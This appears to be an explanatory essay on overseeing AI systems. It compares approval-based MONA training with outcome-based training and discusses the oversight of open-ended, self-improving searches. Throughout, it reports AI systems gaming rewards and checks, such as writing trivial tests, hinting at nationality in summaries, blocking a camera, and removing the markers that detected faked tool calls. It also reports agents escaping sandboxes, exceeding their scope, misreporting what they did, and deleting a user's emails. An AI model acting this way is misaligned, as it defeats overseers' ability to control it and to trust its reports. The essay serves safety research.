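A relevance filter discards an odd subquestion after a model has proposed it. Approval-based oversight can have a more lasting effect, because developers also train the model on the overseer's ratings, so it learns to stop proposing steps that get low ratings. This discourages cheating, but it can also discourage useful exploration, since both may look strange to the overseer.

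### From approved actions to approved steps

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014 as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano hoped that small mistakes in setting this up would make Arthur unhelpful instead of hostile. But he recognised that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits what they can do.

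Process supervision applies a similar idea to each step of a system's work. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* explains Ought's commitment to this approach and contrasts it with training a system on its final results. For an AI that advises a business, Ought (2022) describes the choice as between decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand and decisions that look good afterwards, judged by the company's returns.

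Rating each step isn't enough if training also passes the final reward back to earlier steps. The agent then learns steps that look good and also lead to a high score, even if the score comes from cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it changes what an agent learns to maximise in reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by rewarding what it does:

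| Training method | What the agent learns to maximise at step i, on average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … up to the last step |
| MONA | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

Here rᵢ is the reward for the current step, rᵢ₊₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Aᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the current step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the step led to. An agent trained with MONA therefore gains nothing at step i by setting up a later reward, unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea.

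### A step with a hidden payoff

Suppose that an agent doing research can take a routine step that earns 1 point immediately, or an odd step that earns nothing now but has a 2% chance of leading to a discovery worth 100 points. The overseer sees no use for the odd step and expects nothing further from the routine one. With γ set to 1, the two methods score the steps like this:

| | Routine step | Odd step |
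|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Average later reward | 0 | 2 |
| Overseer's forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Average score in ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 2 |
| Score in MONA | 1 | 0 |

Outcome training can reinforce the odd step, which approval training rejects, but only if the agent is lucky enough to see it succeed. If the agent tries the step 50 times, there is a 36% chance that every attempt fails, and it will learn that the step is worthless. If the discovery comes much later, the training may also credit the wrong step. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how hard it is to trace a single reward at the end of a long task back to the decisions that earned it.

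The overseer can avoid the mistake without foreseeing the discovery. If she believes odd steps of this kind have more than a 1% chance of paying off, her forecast will be above 1 and MONA will favour the odd step too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy when the forecasts match the reward that strategy would go on to collect. The loss therefore comes from the overseer's forecasts, not from short-sighted training alone.

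Good forecasts may be impossible, though. Suppose that 100 unusual steps look the same to the overseer and only one has any promise. A fair forecast for each is 0.02, so she is right to reject them all. Outcome training can still find the promising one by trying every step thousands of times, if attempts use few resources and the reward is accurate.

Both conditions hold in the board game Go. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because a human overseer would have rated it poorly.

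### What does MONA cost in practice?

An approval-trained system's competitiveness is its performance relative to a less supervised system. If it performs much worse, developers have a reason to drop the supervision. Some fields have no less supervised system to compare with. Ought points out that in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, people often can't get outcomes to train on.

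Farquhar and colleagues measured the gap on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. In the third, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, but could score twice by first blocking the camera monitoring the hole.

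| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Higher measured reward, worse code | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Loan decisions | Average reward above 0.4 | Average reward of about 0.4 |
| Boxes and camera | 91.5% cheated, 7.7% did the task as intended | None cheated, 99.9% did the task as intended |

The percentages come from Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, who took them from data that the MONA team had released.

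In the programming task, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for code to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times on an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under ordinary training, the model exceeded this by learning to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary.

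MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training in the first two tasks, but only because the ordinarily trained agents cheated. MONA did better by the standard that the developers cared about. This is good evidence that approval can prevent cheating, but almost no evidence about how much it limits exploration, because in all three tasks the strategy that the overseer would not have endorsed was a bad one. In the grid task, the researchers calculated the approval from a program that already solved the task perfectly, so the agent had nothing better to discover.

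To measure how much approval training reduces useful exploration, researchers would need a task with both a cheat and a legitimate shortcut, neither of which the overseer could foresee. They could then count how often agents trained with each method found the cheat and how often they found the shortcut. They could also vary the number of steps in the shortcut, since a longer one should be harder for agents to find under approval training.

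In the grid task, Farquhar and colleagues also tested versions between the two methods, which counted real rewards over a limited number of coming steps and relied on approval after that. A longer horizon generally made the agent more successful but also more likely to cheat. When they made the camera harder to block, so that cheating took more steps, they could use a longer horizon before cheating appeared. An odd-looking research step would still be rewarded if its payoff fell within the horizon. But nobody knows in advance whether a discovery can be reached in fewer steps than a cheat.

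A realistic overseer may reduce task performance much more than a perfect one. Heath replaced the perfect approval with ratings from a simple program that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The agent may have needed more training, and the absence of cheating isn't very reassuring, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat.

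### The case for the penalty

In the research example, ordinary training would favour the odd step just as strongly if the 100 points came from tampering with the score. Suppose that one in five of the large payoffs comes from tampering that does 400 points of unmeasured damage. The odd step's true average value is then 0.02 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400) = 0, which is worse than the routine step, but the training still scores it at 2.

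The worry about cheating has some empirical support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. It associates reinforcement learning after the initial training with substantially more cheating, but one pair of models isn't enough to tell how general this is.

One advantage of approval is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise a cheat. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who worked on MONA, explains that the early steps of a cheat usually look strange for the task. An overseer who notices this will rate them below ordinary steps, even if she doesn't know what the agent is preparing. A slightly lower rating is enough to steer training away from them.

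This is also the best reason to expect that stepping stones will be lost. A question about light bulbs would have looked strange in a project on calculating machines, and so would a dish-shaped picture in an attempt to breed a skull. An overseer who marks down whatever she can't explain will reject steps like these along with the cheats. If she were asked to be more tolerant, she would let more of both through.

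Approval penalises exploration but still lets some long-term manipulation through. Filan raises an objection from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that an overseer forecasts a step's value by imagining what will follow, and may imagine it wrongly. If an AI is writing a book, she might approve the first paragraph because she expects the book to sell well, without noticing that it will turn into propaganda. The agent then has a reason to write paragraphs that make the imagined book attractive.

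### Agents that exceeded their authority

Several incidents in 2026 strengthened the case for close supervision. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers. They were trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI said more than 1,000 agents were involved.

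On 20 September, another OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline contacted a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

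Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model that it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

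The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in simulated tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out attacks outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation.

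As far as the reports describe them, these agents were pursuing assigned tasks too persistently. That is closer to a problem with following objectives, so the incidents don't show that open-ended exploration is dangerous. The reports also don't compare these agents with agents trained by approval, so they can't show that MONA would have prevented the incidents. They do show that an agent's willingness to push past obstacles becomes a serious problem when an obstacle is the limit of its authority.

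### Ideas, sandboxes and outside systems

An overseer's rating can reflect both whether they think a step will help and whether the agent is allowed to take it. Judging these separately would let the agent try more odd steps where they can do little harm.

Exploring an idea mostly uses computing time. An agent that asks about light bulbs while designing a calculating machine may waste a few minutes, so the overseer can let it continue even without seeing how the question is relevant. The main danger is that the agent comes up with a false idea that persuades people.

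Experiments in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems, carry more risk because the isolation can fail, as it did in July and September. An agent might still be free to run experiments that look pointless, but only if its developers have tested the barriers against an agent that tries to escape and can stop it in much less than two and a half hours.

When an agent acts on outside systems, it can harm people who never agreed to the experiment, and the damage may be irreversible. It makes sense to require approval before every such action, even though some discoveries will be lost. Most stepping stones in research are ideas or experiments, so this rule should prevent far fewer discoveries than requiring approval for everything.

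This kind of permission check works like the minimal criterion in novelty search, but it can't replace approval if developers then train the agent on outcomes. In the programming task, the model was allowed to write tests and to write code, and it cheated by combining the two.

### Making room for odd steps

The easiest remedy is to let the agent explain a step before the overseer rates it. This helps when the agent has noticed a connection that the overseer missed, but not when neither can foresee the benefit, as with the vacuum tube. Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations also make it easier to cheat in a single step, because the agent can earn approval by being persuasive.

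Ought describes a compromise in which overseers select several actions that look about equally good in advance, and a program that predicts long-term results then chooses among them. This could recover some value that the overseers can't see, but an action that looks pointless to them would never reach the program. The agent could also exploit the program by proposing actions the program overrates.

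An exploration budget would let the agent spend, say, a tenth of its steps on things that nobody has to find useful. In the example with 100 unusual steps, a random choice leads to a discovery once in 5,000 tries, so the agent would take about 50,000 steps in total before its first discovery. Those 5,000 tries would have earned 5,000 points as routine steps. After the discovery, the overseer could approve the good step. It earns one point more than a routine step on average, so the agent would have to use it about 5,000 times to make up for the lost points. A budget therefore suits discoveries that people can use repeatedly.

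An agent could abuse the budget by using its free steps to prepare a cheat that raises its ratings in the rated steps. Developers could make this harder by choosing the free steps at random and resetting the sandbox afterwards, keeping only a written report. But then, as with randomly kept subquestions, the agent would almost never make a discovery that takes several odd steps in a row. Granting free steps in blocks solves this problem but also gives the agent time to carry out a longer cheat.

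The overseer could instead rate a whole line of inquiry, such as a week's work on how current crosses a vacuum, and leave the individual steps to the agent. A strange step would no longer need its own justification. However, the agent could hide a harmful step inside an attractive proposal, and it would have far more ways to do so in a week's work than in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each rated unit no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

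The timing of the overseer's rating also matters. If she waits for the results, she is training on outcomes again. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in the loan task when they based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The overseer could instead rate each line of inquiry in advance and use past results only to improve her forecasts for new ones. Even then, a faked success would teach her to approve more work of the same kind, so someone would have to reproduce the result without the agent's help before she relied on it.

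## How can a system with no fixed objective be overseen?

An overseer who rates odd steps at least knows what they should lead to, but in a search for novelty she may not. When a program selects maze robots for closeness to the goal, she can follow its progress from the score, stop the run when a robot arrives, and describe a success in advance. She can't do any of these with a novelty score. That does little harm in a maze, where researchers can check separately whether a robot has reached the goal. It matters much more when a system writes software or proposes experiments and nobody has a list of what it might produce.

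### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by its effect on an observer. The observer studies the system's outputs in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be her average error in predicting output T after studying the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

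- Novelty: for any t and any later output T, there is an even later output T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

These invented errors fit both conditions:

| Outputs studied | Error on output 20 | Error on output 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The first 5 | 4 | 6 |
| The first 15 | 2 | 5 |

The error rises along each row because later outputs are harder to predict from the same amount of study. It decreases down each column because more study makes the predictions more accurate.

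A television showing random dots fails the novelty condition, since the observer soon learns all there is to learn about them. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who already knows all about aircraft.

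The definition is too weak to give an overseer what she needs. If the observer's prediction error falls from 5 to 4.99, that counts as learning, even if she still understands almost nothing. She also chooses which features to predict, so she could get better at predicting an aircraft's speed while learning nothing about whether it will crash.

### When the observer stops learning

If a system's outputs become too complex for people to learn from, it is no longer open-ended for them, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Hughes and colleagues warn that people can then no longer give it informed guidance. An AI with a larger memory might still learn from the same outputs, but people would have to trust its reports.

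An overseer could use the definition to monitor the system. She could show one group of reviewers a short history of its outputs and another group a longer one, then ask both to predict the next batch. If the longer history no longer improved the predictions, she would pause the system.

She could not tell from the alarm what had gone wrong. The outputs might have become too advanced, or they might have turned into noise, which would waste money but pose little danger. The reviewers might also have forgotten what they learned earlier. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading through Wikipedia who forgets what a derivative is and then finds the article on the chain rule harder to follow.

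### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why open-ended systems are hard to steer. They distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents try to do. In ordinary optimisation, the designer directly rewards what she hopes for, but in an open-ended search she has to guess which pressures will eventually produce something good. Her role is therefore closer to regulating an economy than designing a product.

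Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, treated as if somebody had hoped it would produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who have desires of their own and use birth control. Most AI safety research treats this kind of gap between reward and behaviour as a danger. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including art and justice, depends on this gap, so an open-ended search might do better if its agents developed goals beyond those they were rewarded for.

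That is a weak reason for optimism, because humans are judging the process that produced them. Our approval of how we turned out doesn't tell us whether we would approve of what an AI came to value. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that safety may depend on whether the agents share human values or respect human interests, but leave open how likely that is.

The paper also compares two imaginary societies that want the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may also discover new weapons. The other has a central agency that controls what scientists study and share, and it may never get the technology. Real cases give mixed evidence about how much control is possible. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged other wildlife without controlling the pest. The paper offers few confident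 recommendations.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) take the firmer position that developers must deal with these risks before deploying such systems widely, and that one round of safety testing can't be enough. They define an output as acceptably safe at time t if the harm an observer expects from it, given what she has learned so far, is no more than some limit ε. A system can pass at first and later produce an output whose expected harm exceeds the limit.

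The argument applies only to systems whose new outputs can include new ways of doing harm. Novelty alone is not enough, since a program could invent unfamiliar melodies forever without hurting anyone.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two must make the third worse, but they support this with examples rather than a proof. In one example, the registry of add-on skills for OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit reportedly found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that the registry grew faster than it was checked, but not that this was unavoidable.

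### Constraints on every output

An overseer who can't specify a goal may still be able to rule out unacceptable outputs. She can set a rule that every output must meet, like the minimal criterion in novelty search. The rule applies even to outputs that nobody would have thought to inspect, but it covers only the harms that were anticipated when it was written.

The program may also have to run a candidate to find out whether it breaks the rule. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose research on "selective discovery", finding good candidates without ever trying a catastrophic one. A simple test would be to collect as many new robot behaviours as possible without a robot ever hitting a wall. This is difficult because hitting a wall for the first time also counts as new behaviour.

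Rules can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly improve small programs that must check permission before acting. In their main example, the original program checks every time, while an optimised version remembers the answer until the user's access token changes. The optimised version passes all the tests. The service then starts to let someone withdraw permission higher up without changing the token, and the optimised program keeps acting without permission. When the researchers introduced changes like this, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe, while the originals still worked.

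Keeping an archive didn't solve the problem. In 48 further runs using archive code from OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, selecting programs by their old test scores kept an unsafe program in use 22 times, although each of those archives contained a correct one. Retesting the stored programs under the new rules removed every failure on the original tests, but separate tests that the search had never used still found three unsafe programs.

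The team also compared testing the program that runs with testing the program that the model edits next. Out of 72 runs, these ended with an unsafe program in use:

| Choice of program to edit | Choice of program to run | Unsafe on the original tests | Unsafe on separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| Current tests | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| Old scores | Current tests | 0 | 2 |
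| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from testing the programs that are run. This suggests that a search can keep building on a program that breaks the rules, as long as nobody puts that program to use. But the failed programs weren't especially good stepping stones here. When the models repaired a failure, they generally did better if they started again from the original program, although the advantage varied between models.

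These programs had fixed aims, such as lower running costs, so the experiment tests the mechanisms of open-ended search but not a fully open-ended search.

### Isolation

Isolating a system's outputs limits what they can do before anyone understands them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, their system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, in sandboxes with strict time limits and restricted network access. They did not use the resulting agents on real software. In the notes to their published code, they consider overtly malicious actions highly unlikely but warn that code written by the models may still behave destructively.

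A sandbox contains actions but doesn't show whether they are safe, and it can fail, as it did in the OpenAI incidents of 2026. It also stops protecting people once they take something out of it. A robot controller that worked in a simulation may fail in a real building, and a recipe for a dangerous pathogen can do harm as soon as somebody reads it.

### Reviewing samples

People can't read everything in a large archive, but they can read a sample. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are dangerous, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them 63% of the time. If only one output is dangerous, a sample of that size will include it 1% of the time.

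Quality control on a production line can rely on a small sample because the items are alike. An open-ended search keeps outputs because they differ, so reviewers learn less about the rest from a sample. They could focus on outputs with many descendants or sudden jumps in score, but they would then miss dangerous outputs that look ordinary.

Sheth and colleagues suggest having lightweight automated monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. The monitors work better if the system leaves a readable record. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that people can inspect what agents have learned when the agents store their lessons as text, and it reports finding apparent reward hacking during that learning. However, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can game whatever a monitor measures, and that monitoring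 defences weaken as the model becomes more capable.

### Tracing a lineage back to faked tests

A lineage record shows which earlier version each output came from and what changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps one for every agent in its archive, and these records helped researchers find an agent that had defeated a safety check.

When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents, sometimes imitated a tool call in text instead of making one. In one published log, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, such a log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as properly tested.

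Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They scored each new agent on three programming tasks, with up to one point per task for not faking tool use. An agent that did this could earn up to one more point for actually using tools whenever it called the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

To detect faked tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents, because agents gamed the check more often when they could see it. They also told the agents not to change the markers.

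Over 150 rounds, two agents stood out:

| Agent | Score | What its lineage contained |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.67 | Better records of tool use, followed by attempts to remove faked results from the text |
| 114 | 2.0 | Two modifications, the second of which removed the markers |

Agent 114 still faked tool use. Without the markers, the check could no longer detect this, so the score rose to its maximum. A search guided by this score would have favoured agent 114 over agent 96, which had partly solved the problem.

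The edit looks innocent in the code. It replaces the markers with a tidier, structured record, and a comment describes it that way. The agent couldn't see the check, so it may not have been trying to defeat it. The edit would have raised the score whether or not it was, so an overseer can't rely on signs of bad intent.

Sakana AI says the lineage record let the researchers catch the problem quickly. The record led them to the exact edit, but someone still had to read it and know what the markers were for. That is manageable with 150 agents and a check the researchers had designed themselves. It would be much harder with a million agents, or with an edit whose effect appeared only after 50 more modifications. Sakana AI says more work is needed to prevent such cheating.

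A record is also useless if nobody reads it in time. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. The user noticed the change in the agent's behaviour two weeks later.

### Which change caused the failure?

Even a complete lineage shows only the order of events, so to find a cause, an overseer has to know what would have happened without a particular change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal assistants that update their own instructions, memory or tools. It gave an assistant a series of everyday tasks, stopped further updates, and then compared it on later tasks with a copy that had never updated itself. In one example, feedback on an early task led to a new instruction that was useful at the time. The assistant later applied it in the wrong setting and disclosed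 access information that the task didn't require, while the unchanged copy kept that information private.

The updated assistants usually completed more tasks but also had safety failures that their unchanged copies didn't. The researchers deliberately searched for tasks on which the updated assistant would fail and the copy would not, so the results don't show how common such failures are. They do show that a useful change can cause harm later without anybody attacking the system. Das and colleagues report that monitoring the assistants' written reasoning caught unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

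The comparison is harder in a long open-ended run. If an overseer removes one early change and restarts the run, the new one may soon have little in common with the old one, and she can't tell which of the many differences mattered. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest copying a search partway through and continuing each copy with different random choices. If the copies all reach similar results, the overseer has some reason to think the system is predictable.

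### Tests that stop the run

An open-ended search has no fixed objective, but its overseers can decide in advance what would make them stop it. They could test regularly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into other computers, and halt the search when an agent passes a threshold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it can't modify, which evaluates the rest of the system and can halt it.

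These tests detect only abilities that somebody thought to test for, and only after an agent has them. Abilities can also improve sharply between one test and the next, much as AdaEvolve's circle-packing score did in its first iteration. Sheth and colleagues propose a complexity budget, which limits how much each output may differ from the last. Small steps would give the tests time to work and make the outputs easier to learn from, but the search would lose any discovery that depends on a large jump.

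Another possible trigger is a measure of how far the system has drifted. *SAHOO* (2026) combines several signs of change in a self-improving model's outputs into a Goal Drift Index. This suits a model that is supposed to keep the same goal. In an open-ended search, the operators want change, so the index would either trigger constantly or need some other way to separate good changes from bad ones. The paper leaves for future work whether a system could learn to evade the index.

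A failed test doesn't stop anything unless a rule specifies what happens next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at 14 cases in which the program in use and both of its proposed replacements had failed. Keeping the current program until a better one was found left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while restoring the original program made all 14 safe. In a separate test, where a change in the rules had made every stored program unsafe, the only protection was to pause until a new program passed.

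The overseer also needs a way to stop the system without its cooperation. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that shortened its own context and, in doing so, lost an instruction to ask before acting. It then began to delete a user's emails, and the user couldn't halt it remotely.

### Would a fixed objective be safer?

Giving these systems a fixed objective can create false assurance, because a system may raise its score without doing what anybody wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dirt it collects, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. An overseer who watched only the score would think the robot was doing extremely well.

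The faked tests are a real example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the search a precise number to maximise, and an agent that had disabled the check got the perfect score. They link this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target, and to earlier arguments that optimising such measures often produces bad results.

Their case shows that a score is not enough, but not that oversight is easier without one. Searches for novelty exploit their scores too, as the robots did when they drove out of the open maze. The researchers could recognise agent 114 as a failure only because they knew what they had wanted it to do. If they had asked only for interesting new agents, one that reorganised its own log might have looked like a success.

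An overseer can test for what she wants without letting the search select for it. Lehman and Stanley did this when they checked whether a robot had reached the goal but chose parents only for novelty. The separate tests in the permissions experiment worked similarly and caught failures that the selection tests had missed. This protection weakens each time operators throw away a run that fails the separate tests and start again, because they are then selecting for whatever passes those tests, including any failures the tests can't detect.
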